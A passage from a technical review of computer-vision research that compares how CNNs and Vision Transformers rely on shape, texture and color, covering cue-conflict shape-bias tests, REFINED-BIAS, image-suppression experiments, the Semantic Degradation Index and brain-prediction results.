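| Procrustes | Activations after the best rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | Activations after the best linear mapping | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Correlated directions, weighted by importance | 1.55 |
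| SVCCA | Correlated directions among the main components | 1.02 |

CNNs and ViTs look more alike under measures that allow more transformation of one network's activations before comparing them. A linear mapping can hide much of the difference between a CNN and a ViT, so the two families may share more information than the geometry of their activations suggests. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the greater similarity reflects real convergence or a weakness of the flexible measures.

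When all seven measures were combined into one similarity score, supervised CNNs and supervised ViTs formed separate clusters, which fits the 2021 study. But self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised ViTs than to supervised ResNets. The hybrids ConvNeXt and Swin grouped with ViTs trained by masked reconstruction, which is unexpected given both their architecture and their training objective.

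On this evidence, the training objective can matter more than the architecture, even when the training images are the same. But the ranking depends on the method, since RSA alone roughly separated CNNs from transformers. Both studies also reduce each pair of models to a single score, so they can't show whether the objective matters as much in early layers, where convolution and attention differ most in reach.

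## Tests that set shape against texture

A similarity score can show that two layers treat the same images as alike, but not which features of those images the layers respond to. One way to find out is to give a network images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and see which object it predicts. Much of the evidence that CNNs and ViTs use shape differently comes from one set of such images.

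### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the common account that a CNN's early layers detect edges, later layers assemble them into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognize whole shapes. Some findings didn't fit this account. CNNs could still classify images after researchers had scrambled their layout, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its texture. But a network trained on photographs may fail on sketches because it has never seen any. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted fairly natural-looking images in which shape and texture conflict, now known as cue-conflict images.

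The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bicycle and oven, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture picture is typically a patch of skin or fur that fills the frame. For a man-made object, it often shows many copies of the object, such as a mass of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four CNNs in the study classified correctly.

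They combined the pictures by style transfer, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image until its activations in a pretrained CNN meet two targets. The activations should resemble those of the object photograph position by position, which preserves the contours. They should also have the same Gram matrix as the activations of the texture picture. If $F_{pa}$ is the activation of channel $a$ at position $p$, the Gram matrix is

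$$G_{ab} = \sum_p F_{pa}F_{pb}$$

An entry in the matrix is large if two channels tend to be active in the same places. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where, which is a reasonable working definition of texture. This procedure produced 1,280 cue-conflict images, 80 per category.

If a network names the category of the shape for $n_s$ images and the category of the texture for $n_t$, then

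$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

The shape bias score leaves out every image for which the network's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture, and there can be many of these. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a ResNet-50 whose answer matched the shape for 11.7% of the images and the texture for 48.4%. Its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%, which leaves out the remaining 39.9% of the images.

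### People and four CNNs

In the original experiment, ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, then saw a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not favor shape or texture. Among the answers that matched one or the other, 95.9% matched the shape. The four CNNs, all trained on ImageNet, scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

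The same study contains strong evidence that this preference for texture is not a weakness of convolution itself. Geirhos and colleagues made a second version of ImageNet, called Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so its texture no longer helps to predict its label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, with no change to its architecture.

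They also checked that local texture was no longer enough to solve the task. BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 with small receptive fields. One limited to 9 × 9 pixels reached a top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the network's five best guesses) of 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% on the stylized images. The ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9% and 79.0%. So a network can do well on ImageNet by learning textures, and a CNN will learn to use shape if textures stop being useful.

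### Higher scores in Vision Transformers

Three studies from 2021 compared ViTs with CNNs on the cue-conflict images, and all three found that ViTs generally had a higher shape bias. The studies differed in how closely they matched the networks they compared.

In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared four ViTs (B/16, B/32, L/16 and L/32) with one ResNet-50. The ViTs had a higher shape bias. All five models had trained on both ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and the standard ImageNet, but even the smallest of these ViTs has more than three times as many parameters as a ResNet-50.

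The researchers also asked whether the ViTs made the same mistakes as people. On a measure that compares which images a network and a person get wrong, the ViTs were more like people than the ResNet was. The ResNet was closer to people on another measure, which compares what each category is mistaken for, such as a car for a truck, across 16 × 15 = 240 kinds of error. Tuli and colleagues point out that shape bias counts only answers that match the shape or the texture. Most of these errors therefore don't affect it, so a network can become more like people in shape bias while becoming less like them in its other mistakes.

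In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) compared models that were closer in size. DeiT-S, a small ViT with 22 million parameters, had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 with 23 million when both had trained on ImageNet. But ViTs usually train with heavy data augmentation, which can also raise shape bias. When the researchers trained DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet without augmentation, its shape bias rose to 93%, close to the human level, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 52.5%.

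Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021) made the widest of the three comparisons, testing twenty ready-made networks in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*. The table lists about half of them in order of score.

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CNN | 138 | 16.1% |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer with local windows | 28 | 25.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 26 | 26.2% |
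| DeiT-Tiny | ViT | 5 | 29.4% |
| AlexNet | CNN | 61 | 29.8% |
| MLP-Mixer Base | Neither convolution nor attention | 60 | 36.9% |
| DeiT-Small | ViT | 22 | 38.3% |
| Swin-Large | Transformer with local windows | 197 | 40.2% |
| DeiT-Base | ViT | 86 | 42.3% |
| ViT-Base | ViT | 86 | 49.1% |
| ViT-Large | ViT | 304 | 55.4% |

The plain ViTs score highest, but attention explains the whole ranking poorly. Swin-Tiny scores slightly below ResNet-50 despite using attention, and MLP-Mixer scores above all four CNNs in the study without it. DeiT-Base and ViT-Base have essentially the same architecture but were trained differently, and their scores differ by almost seven points.

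Scores also vary between studies of nominally the same network. AlexNet scores 42.9% in the original experiment, 28.2% in Hermann et al. and 29.8% in Morrison et al., so a gap of a few points between a CNN and a ViT means little when their scores come from different studies.

### Changing the training instead of the architecture

Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause of texture bias by changing one part of the training at a time. Standard training uses random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop often cuts off an object's outline but keeps much of its texture. Training on central crops instead raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%, and that of AlexNet from 28.2% to 37.5%.

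They then added other simple distortions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Color distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
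| Three times as many passes through the data | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final ResNet-50 has a higher shape bias than any of the ViTs that Morrison and colleagues tested. Its shape bias rose because it gave the shape label for more images (38.3%, up from 11.7%) and the texture label for fewer (23.3%, down from 48.4%). But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points.

The training objective had a smaller effect. ResNet-50 scored 21.9% with ordinary labels, 32.3% when it had learned to tell how far an image had been rotated, and 14.4% with an objective that groups distorted copies of the same image. SimCLR, which also trains a network to match different views of an image, gave 37.0%. That looks like a large benefit of learning without labels, until one sees the control. A supervised ResNet-50 with SimCLR's augmentation scored 40.4%, so the distortions probably account for the difference.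 (For these comparisons, the researchers froze the convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top, which is why the supervised score isn't exactly 19.5%.)

Hermann and colleagues also replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention and trained both versions with the same settings. The attention network scored 20.2% and the convolutional one 23.2%. This is the cleanest test of the operation itself, and attention showed no advantage. But the attention covered only small neighborhoods, seven positions across, so the global attention in a ViT could still have an effect.

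Vishniakov and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with ViT, which does use global attention, at several network sizes. The supervised networks were trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K.

| Training | Architecture | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ConvNeXt | 31.6% | 33.3% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Supervised | ViT | 35.0% | 39.8% | 51.3% | 57.1% |
| CLIP | ConvNeXt | – | 45.9% | 56.9% | 67.0% |
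| CLIP | ViT | – | 46.4% | 53.9% | 58.5% |

With supervised training, the ViT leads at every size, by up to 15.8 points. With CLIP training, the gap at Base size is half a point, and the CNN leads at the larger sizes. The Huge ConvNeXt beats the Huge ViT by 8.5 points, though it has 350 million parameters and the ViT has 632 million.

Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that supervised ViTs score higher because convolution is local and so favors local texture. If that were the main reason, the CNN should also trail the ViT under CLIP training, and it doesn't. However, the CLIP results can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because the captioned images are different from ImageNet's and far more numerous. The Large and Huge CLIP networks also trained on about five times as many pairs as the Base ones, so the increase from left to right in the lower rows isn't due to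 network size alone.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

A CNN's shape bias can change without further training. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, added a Top-K step to pretrained versions of AlexNet and VGG-16. For each channel, Top-K keeps the activations with the largest absolute values across the image and sets the rest to zero. With 10% or 20% of the activations kept, the CNNs' shape bias matched or exceeded that of the leading ViTs on the same benchmark.

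The researchers proposed that strong activations carry mostly structure and weak ones mostly texture. To test this, they generated images to match a VGG-16's Gram matrices, computed with and without the strongest activations. Without those activations, the images lost much of their structure but kept texture. This evidence is visual, and the effect of Top-K on shape bias varied a lot between object categories.

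Experiments that trained networks with Top-K provide firmer evidence, because they also report accuracy on ordinary images. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on two sets of ten ImageNet categories. Adding a Top-K step that kept 20% of the activations raised accuracy on stylized test images from 49.3% to 55.4% in one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% in the other. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose slightly. Another version replaced the surviving activations in each channel with their average, so that within a channel they differed only in position. This network still matched or beat the ordinary ResNet-18 on stylized images, which suggests that the positions of a channel's strong activations carry a good deal of information about shape.

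Sparse autoencoders also discard weak activations, but they generally choose among features, while this Top-K step chooses among positions within a channel. If a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction loses weak activations that carry texture, it could push a network toward classifying by shape. Researchers could check for this by measuring shape bias before and after replacing the original activations with the reconstruction.

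### Problems with the images and the ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the cue-conflict test's images and scoring are both unreliable.

Style transfer defines shape and texture by a CNN's activations, and these definitions may not match human ones. Kim and colleagues compared how well networks recognize each category in the stylized images, in silhouettes and in outline drawings. If the stylized shapes are good substitutes for real ones, the same categories should be easy to recognize in all three. Accuracy on the stylized shapes correlated with accuracy on outlines but not on silhouettes, so the stylized images seem to preserve local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the textures was also related to accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that the texture images contain some shape, as a texture made of many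 small bottles would.

The two cues also differ in strength. Style transfer has no setting that makes shape and texture equally easy to recognize, and in some images, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin, one of them practically disappears. When researchers asked 22 people to name both categories in cue-conflict images, the participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. This casts some doubt on the human score of 95.9%, since people may have named the shape partly because they couldn't make out the texture. CNNs mostly named the texture in the same images, so they do differ from people, but perhaps as much in which cues they can recognize as in which they favor.

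Another problem is that the test ignores answers outside its 16 categories. Suppose a network's top three answers, in order, are rabbit, cat and dog. Rabbit isn't one of the categories, so the test records "cat", which may match the image's shape. For CNNs trained on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that the top answer among all categories matched the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. When answers were restricted to the test's categories, these figures rose to 20% and 30%.

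This changes the shape bias more in some networks than in others. For a standard ResNet-50, it rises only slightly, from just under 20% with all categories to 22% with the restricted ones. The change is larger for adversarially trained networks, which learn to classify correctly despite tiny pixel changes designed to mislead them. The score of one such ResNet-50 falls from 90% to 74%.

The most general objection to shape bias is that it is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognizes either shape or texture. A network that names the shape for 8% of the images and the texture for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that names them for 80% and 20%. The score can rise because a network gets better at recognizing shape or because it gets worse at recognizing texture. For example, when Kim and colleagues stored the numbers in ResNets with less and less precision, shape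 bias on the cue-conflict images went up while accuracy on ordinary photographs went down.

### Testing each cue on its own

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate images. It uses ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, with 300 images each. To make a shape image, the researchers isolate the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of several sizes from inside the object and rearrange them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

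The score uses the rank of the correct category among all the network's answers. If the correct category has rank $r_i$ for image $i$, then over the $N$ shape images

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct category ranks first for one image, second for another and tenth for a third, shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 ≈ 0.53. Texture sensitivity uses the same formula on the texture images. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, and it can be reported alongside them instead of alone.

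| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 9-pixel receptive field | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, a modern training recipe | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 |

On the new test, the standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 (0.50 if calculated from the published sensitivities), compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The debate about texture bias began with this network, but on the new test it is about equally good at shape and texture.

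It doesn't follow that the old result was wrong. The cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when both are present, and REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can use each one alone. A network could be equally good at both and still name the texture whenever they conflict. The balance also depends on which categories the test includes. People's accuracies of 99% and 87% would give a texture preference of 0.47, very close to that of ResNet-50, so the new ratio barely registers the difference between people and CNNs that the old one made so large. (People chose from a short list of categories and the score here uses accuracy instead of rank, so this is only a rough comparison.)

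The sensitivities are more informative than the shape-bias ratio. With the modern recipe in the table, ResNet-50's shape sensitivity rises from 0.56 to 0.85, but its shape bias on the cue-conflict images falls slightly, from 22% to 20%. Strong adversarial training lowers both sensitivities but raises the shape bias to 74%, so someone who looked only at shape bias would conclude that the network had learned much more about shape.

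Kim and colleagues validated their test, REFINED-BIAS, on 32 versions of ResNet-50. They expected four groups of training methods to increase the preference for shape and adversarial training to leave it unchanged, and the REFINED-BIAS results matched all five expectations. The cue-conflict test showed only one of the four expected increases, for methods that distort texture. Two other groups showed no significant change, and the fourth, networks trained on mixed or partly masked images, scored lower than the standard ResNet-50. The cue-conflict test also showed a large increase for adversarial training. The matches are weaker support for REFINED-BIAS than they seem, because the expectations might be wrong. For example, adversarial training could well make a network rely less on fine texture. The agreement with expectations also largely disappeared when the researchers used categories without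 a distinctive shape or texture.

The transformers Swin and CMT have higher shape sensitivity than the plain ViT. CMT combines convolution with global attention, and Swin starts with attention in small windows. Kim and colleagues conclude that combining local details into larger structures helps a network recognize shape. That would be consistent with the test's use of outline drawings, whose fine contours a 16-pixel patch grid may handle poorly. But Swin-B and CMT-B are also more accurate on ImageNet, at 83.1% and 84.5% against 79.0% for ViT-B, so some of their advantage may come from being better networks overall. CMT's lower texture sensitivity suggests that being a better network isn't the whole explanation.

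Kim and colleagues avoid comparing CNNs with transformers directly because the transformers had trained with stronger augmentation. Their ResNet-50 results support this caution, since the model's shape sensitivity is well below ViT-B's with standard training but above it with modern recipes. Receptive field size also matters, up to a point. As a BagNet's receptive field grows from 9 to 17 to 33 pixels, its shape sensitivity rises from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.24, and the full ResNet-50, whose receptive field covers the whole image, reaches 0.56. Once the receptive field is that large, the difference between training recipes is larger than the difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B.

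### From a network's answer to its representation

These scores describe a network's final answer, and the last layers can discard information that earlier layers contain. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on AlexNet and ResNet-50 to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified the shape for 77.9% of the images and the texture for 65.6%, although the network's own classifications matched the texture more often. In ResNet-50, before average pooling, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to read out after this pooling, and also in the AlexNet layers that produce the classification.

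A low shape bias is therefore no reason to expect a sparse autoencoder trained on a CNN's middle layers to find few shape features. A linear probe can find information that the network never uses, so removing a feature and measuring the effect on the network's answer would be a better test of use. Critics of the cue-conflict test have also tried weakening shape or texture in ordinary images, which avoids strange combinations of one object's shape with another's texture.

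A high score also doesn't show what kind of shape a network uses. The network might answer "cat" because of two pointed ears, without using the arrangement of the parts (configural shape).

Even within one network, the shape-bias score can depend on which token the prediction comes from. Naseer and colleagues added an extra token to DeiT-S and trained it to imitate a CNN with a high shape bias, while the usual CLS token learned to classify. Predictions from the CLS token had a shape bias of 39% and an ImageNet accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 47% and 67.7% for the extra token. Both tokens draw on the same patches through the same layers, so neither score measures the shape bias of the whole representation.

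## Tests that weaken shape or texture in ordinary images

Cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. In an ordinary photograph they agree, since a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. A network's preference in a conflict therefore doesn't measure its feature reliance, which is how much accuracy it loses when one kind of information becomes weaker in ordinary images.

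A network can prefer texture whenever it conflicts with shape, yet not rely on texture to recognize objects in ordinary images. Suppose a network gives each category points and picks the highest total. A cat's shape adds 3 points to "cat", its fur adds 4, and nothing else in the picture gives any category more than 1. If elephant skin adds 4 points to "elephant", a cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "cat" and 4 for "elephant", so the network picks "elephant". If every object works this way, the network's shape bias is 0%. But in a photograph of a cat with the fur smoothed away, "cat" still has the highest total, with 3 points against at most 1 for any other category.

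### Shuffled pieces and smoothed fur

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much models rely on shape, texture and color by weakening each in photographs. To weaken shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid gives pieces about 75 pixels wide and mainly destroys the overall arrangement, or global shape. A 6 × 6 grid gives pieces about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts also break up parts such as ears and wheels, weakening local shape. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar color and so smooths fur while mostly preserving strong edges. They removed color by converting the images to grayscale.

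They checked these transformations with two measures of fine detail for texture and two of edges for shape, scaled so that an unaltered image scores 1. The bilateral filter lowered the texture score to 0.52 and the shape score to 0.80. The 6 × 6 shuffle lowered the shape score to 0.18 and left the texture score at 1.00. Each transformation mainly affects its target, but by these measures the shuffle removes much more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

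The test used 16 everyday categories with 50 photographs each, mostly the ones a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose a category name or "not clear". The original cue-conflict experiment had people choose from icons, which Burgert and colleagues suspect steered them toward shape. For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all ImageNet labels in each category and counted an answer as correct only if the total for the right category exceeded 0.5.

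The table gives retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

| | Parameters (millions) | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 26 | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 26 | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
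| ConvNeXt | 29 | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 29 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 30 | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 24 | 92.6% | 42.3% | 89.7% | 95.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 5 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvMixer | 21 | 92.0% | 43.7% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
| ViT | 87 | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 87 | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
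| Swin | 88 | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 87 | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when texture is weakened but only 28% when local shape is weakened. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Reliance on local shape was greater than reliance on texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Corn, zebra and stone wall were among the categories with unusually low reliance on local shape.

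Training makes a large difference. With a modern recipe, the same ResNet-50 architecture keeps 62% instead of 28%. One likely reason is CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another and so trains the network on images that have been cut up. In the training settings that Burgert and colleagues compiled, every network that keeps more than 60% was trained with CutMix, and ConvMixer is the only network below 60% that was also trained with it. The training images matter too. ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and many trained on medical images depended heavily on color.

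### Are Vision Transformers more shape-oriented?

The plain ViT keeps 64% under local shape suppression, close to the modern ResNet-50's 62%, and their other scores are also similar. Burgert and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers are not inherently more shape-oriented than CNNs, but that conclusion depends heavily on one ViT. DeiT and Swin keep 73% and 71%, more than any of the CNNs, though they also have about three times as many parameters as the ConvNeXts.

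A high score in the local-shape column means that the network keeps its accuracy after shuffling, either because it depends less on local shape or because the pieces still contain enough of it. A high score is therefore not evidence that the network is shape-oriented.

The CLIP ViT matches people almost exactly, at 76%, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that training with captions encourages more human-like representations. But the same score can have different causes. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) shuffled or rotated the patches of images until people could hardly recognize them. ViTs still classified many of these images correctly, so the information inside the patches is often enough for a ViT even when it isn't enough for a person. A ViT trained only on shuffled images reached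 79.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, about 5 points below the standard version, but did 17 points worse on artistic renditions of the same categories.

Shuffling may also affect the two families differently for reasons unrelated to shape. Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT models kept more accuracy than CNNs after shuffling, and that performance was highest when the shuffled pieces matched the models' patches. Shuffling then reorders the tokens without changing the pixels in any of them. The 37-pixel pieces don't line up with 16-pixel patches, so some tokens straddle a border, but others remain intact. A CNN's filters slide across every border and respond to the artificial edges.

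Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these borders by drawing the lines from a shuffled image onto the original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone lowered the modern ResNet-50's score to 55%, compared with 34% for full shuffling, so about two thirds of its loss could come from the lines. For ConvNeXtV2 the figures were 91% and 35%, so the lines account for little of its loss. The lines also interrupt real contours, so this control doesn't measure only artifacts. They ran it on three CNNs but no ViTs.

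The results also depend on the scoring rule. When the researchers dropped the 0.5 threshold and counted a network's top category as its answer, ConvNeXtV2's score for local shape rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with the CLIP ViT's. They reported scores under this rule for only three CNNs, and the ViTs' scores might rise too.

### The strength of the transformations

Comparing reliance on shape with reliance on texture requires two transformations that are about equally damaging. An earlier test shows how much the result depends on this. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) removed texture with a process that spreads color along edges but hardly across them. To remove shape, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same image. A ResNet-101's accuracy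 fell from 98.9% to 32.6% without texture, but only to 84.8% without shape. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite for ResNet-50, although both shape tests used a similar number of pieces.

To compensate, Heinert and colleagues divided each accuracy by the average for all 43 networks in their study. This shows which networks lean toward texture compared with the others, but not whether networks overall rely more on texture or on shape. On this scale, CNNs leaned more toward texture than transformers did, as in the cue-conflict tests. But the CNNs ranged from 0.36 for ResNet-101 to 0.56 for a large ConvNeXt, where 0.5 means balanced.

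Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) focus on this problem in their reply to Burgert and colleagues, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. A fall in accuracy reflects both how much a network relies on a feature and how much category information the transformation destroys. The measures of edges and fine detail can't separate the two. For example, moving an image sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape scores but leaves the object just as easy to recognize.

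### The Semantic Degradation Index

Jiang and colleagues' Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) estimates how much harder the categories are to tell apart after a transformation. The calculation doesn't use any of the networks under test.

1. A fixed formula describes each image. It shrinks the image to 128 × 128 pixels and divides it into one, four and sixteen regions, 21 in total. In each region and color channel, a wavelet transform measures the amount of detail at different scales and orientations.
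2. The researchers use the unaltered images to build a reference space. Principal component analysis reduces the measurements to at most 512 numbers. Linear discriminant analysis then finds up to 15 directions that best separate the 16 categories, relative to the spread within each category.
3. They place the altered images in the same space, without fitting anything again.
4. They calculate the separability $J$ of the categories before and after the change, and the index from the ratio of the two:

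$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k\lVert \mu_k-\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\lVert z_i-\mu_k\rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SDI} = 1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the position of image $i$, $\mu_k$ is the average position of the $n_k$ images in category $k$, and $\mu$ is the average position of all images. The numerator measures how far apart the categories are, and the denominator measures how scattered the images are within each category.

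For example, two cats might lie at positions 1 and 3 along a single direction, and two trucks at 7 and 9. The category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so $J$ = 36/4 = 9. If blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the trucks to 6 and 8, $J$ falls to 16/4 = 4, and the SDI is 1 − 4/9 ≈ 0.56. An SDI of 0 would mean that the categories are as easy to separate as before blurring.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion to weaken shape. Grid distortion moves the points of a grid laid over the image and stretches the areas between them, which bends the image without cutting it. They applied both at many strengths and plotted how much accuracy each network kept against the SDI. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. By this measure, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, which is the opposite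 of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

The study also gives results for one fixed strength of each transformation. These settings are not matched by SDI.

| Network | Family | Blur | Distortion | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 64.1% | 72.3% | 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | 64.4% | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet | CNN | 75.5% | 72.7% | 94.1% |
| InceptionV3 | CNN | 66.5% | 70.0% | 90.4% |
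| MobileNetV4 | CNN | 71.0% | 72.1% | 95.4% |
| **CNN average** | | 68.3% | 72.3% | 91.5% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 79.5% | 84.2% | 96.9% |
| BEiTv2 | ViT | 86.6% | 87.2% | 98.8% |
| DeiT-III | ViT | 93.5% | 85.3% | 99.1% |
| ViT, ImageNet | ViT | 73.1% | 78.4% | 90.3% |
| ViT, CLIP | ViT | 85.2% | 85.9% | 95.1% |
| **Transformer average** | | 83.6% | 84.2% | 96.1% |

The transformers lead the CNNs by 15 points under blur and 12 under distortion. Under blur, however, the transformers differ from one another by up to 20 points, and the ImageNet ViT does worse than EfficientNet. DeiT-III does best, probably in part because its training recipe includes blurred and grayscale images. Under distortion, every transformer does better than every CNN, although when Jiang and colleagues varied the distortion strength, CNNs and ViTs performed similarly at low SDI values and differed mainly at high ones.

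### Predicting brain activity from altered images

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the transformers' advantage also appears in their internal features, using functional MRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs. For each person and each point on the brain's surface, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the measured response from a network's features for the unaltered photograph. They then kept the formulas fixed, gave the networks blurred or distorted versions of new photographs, and compared the predictions with people's responses to the *original* versions. The score is the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses, divided by the highest value the noise in the recordings allows.

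Blur and distortion each made predictions worse for both families, but less so for ViTs. The researchers present this as brain maps averaged over each family, not as a single number, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

This result shows that the ViTs' advantage extends beyond their final classifications, because the features that predict brain activity are also more stable. It doesn't show that ViTs respond to blur as a brain does, because the participants never saw the altered photographs. A network whose features didn't change at all under blur would predict the recorded brain activity just as well from blurred photographs, even if blur greatly changed people's brain responses.

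### Weighing the two studies

The SDI cannot fully explain why the result reversed. Four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion at the fixed settings, before any matching. Jiang and colleagues had also changed the main transformation for both shape and texture. To isolate the SDI's effect, they could calculate it for patch shuffling and bilateral filtering and repeat the comparison with those transformations.

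The two shape transformations also remove different information. Distortion bends an outline but mostly keeps neighboring parts together, so a bird's eye stays near its beak, whereas shuffling can move the eye to the other side of the image. A network that depends on which parts are next to each other would therefore perform much better on distorted images than on shuffled ones.

Blur also weakens shape, so it isn't a pure test of texture either. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, Gaussian blur lowered the shape score to 0.66, compared with 0.80 for the bilateral filter, so a CNN that relied on fine contours would also lose accuracy under blur. Both studies' results are consistent with CNNs depending on fine local detail, but neither study separates small contours from texture well enough to show which matters more.

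The SDI has two weaknesses. It measures how much category information remains in an image's wavelet features, which may differ from how much a network or a person could still use. The reference space is also fitted to the same 800 images that provide the baseline. With up to 512 numbers per image, the analysis can separate those images partly by chance features, so even a harmless change could lower the separability. Testing the space on unaltered images left out of the fit would show how serious this problem is. Jiang and colleagues did find broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability.

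Burgert and colleagues also tested people, who lost about 24% of their accuracy to the 6 × 6 shuffle and 2% to the texture filter. This fits the objection that shuffling destroys more information about the category than the filter does, but it could also mean that people rely more on shape than on texture.

Both studies use photographs chosen largely by how confidently a ResNet-50 classified them. The basic ResNet-50 gets 95.4% of the unaltered images right, more than any other network Burgert and colleagues tested, including several that are more accurate on ImageNet as a whole. The images evidently suit that network, but it's hard to predict how this affects the comparison between shape and texture.

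Kim and colleagues also criticize the suppression test because it did not show the increase in shape preference they expected, even in networks trained on images designed to encourage the use of shape. This is weaker evidence against the test than it may seem, because the test measures reliance rather than preference.

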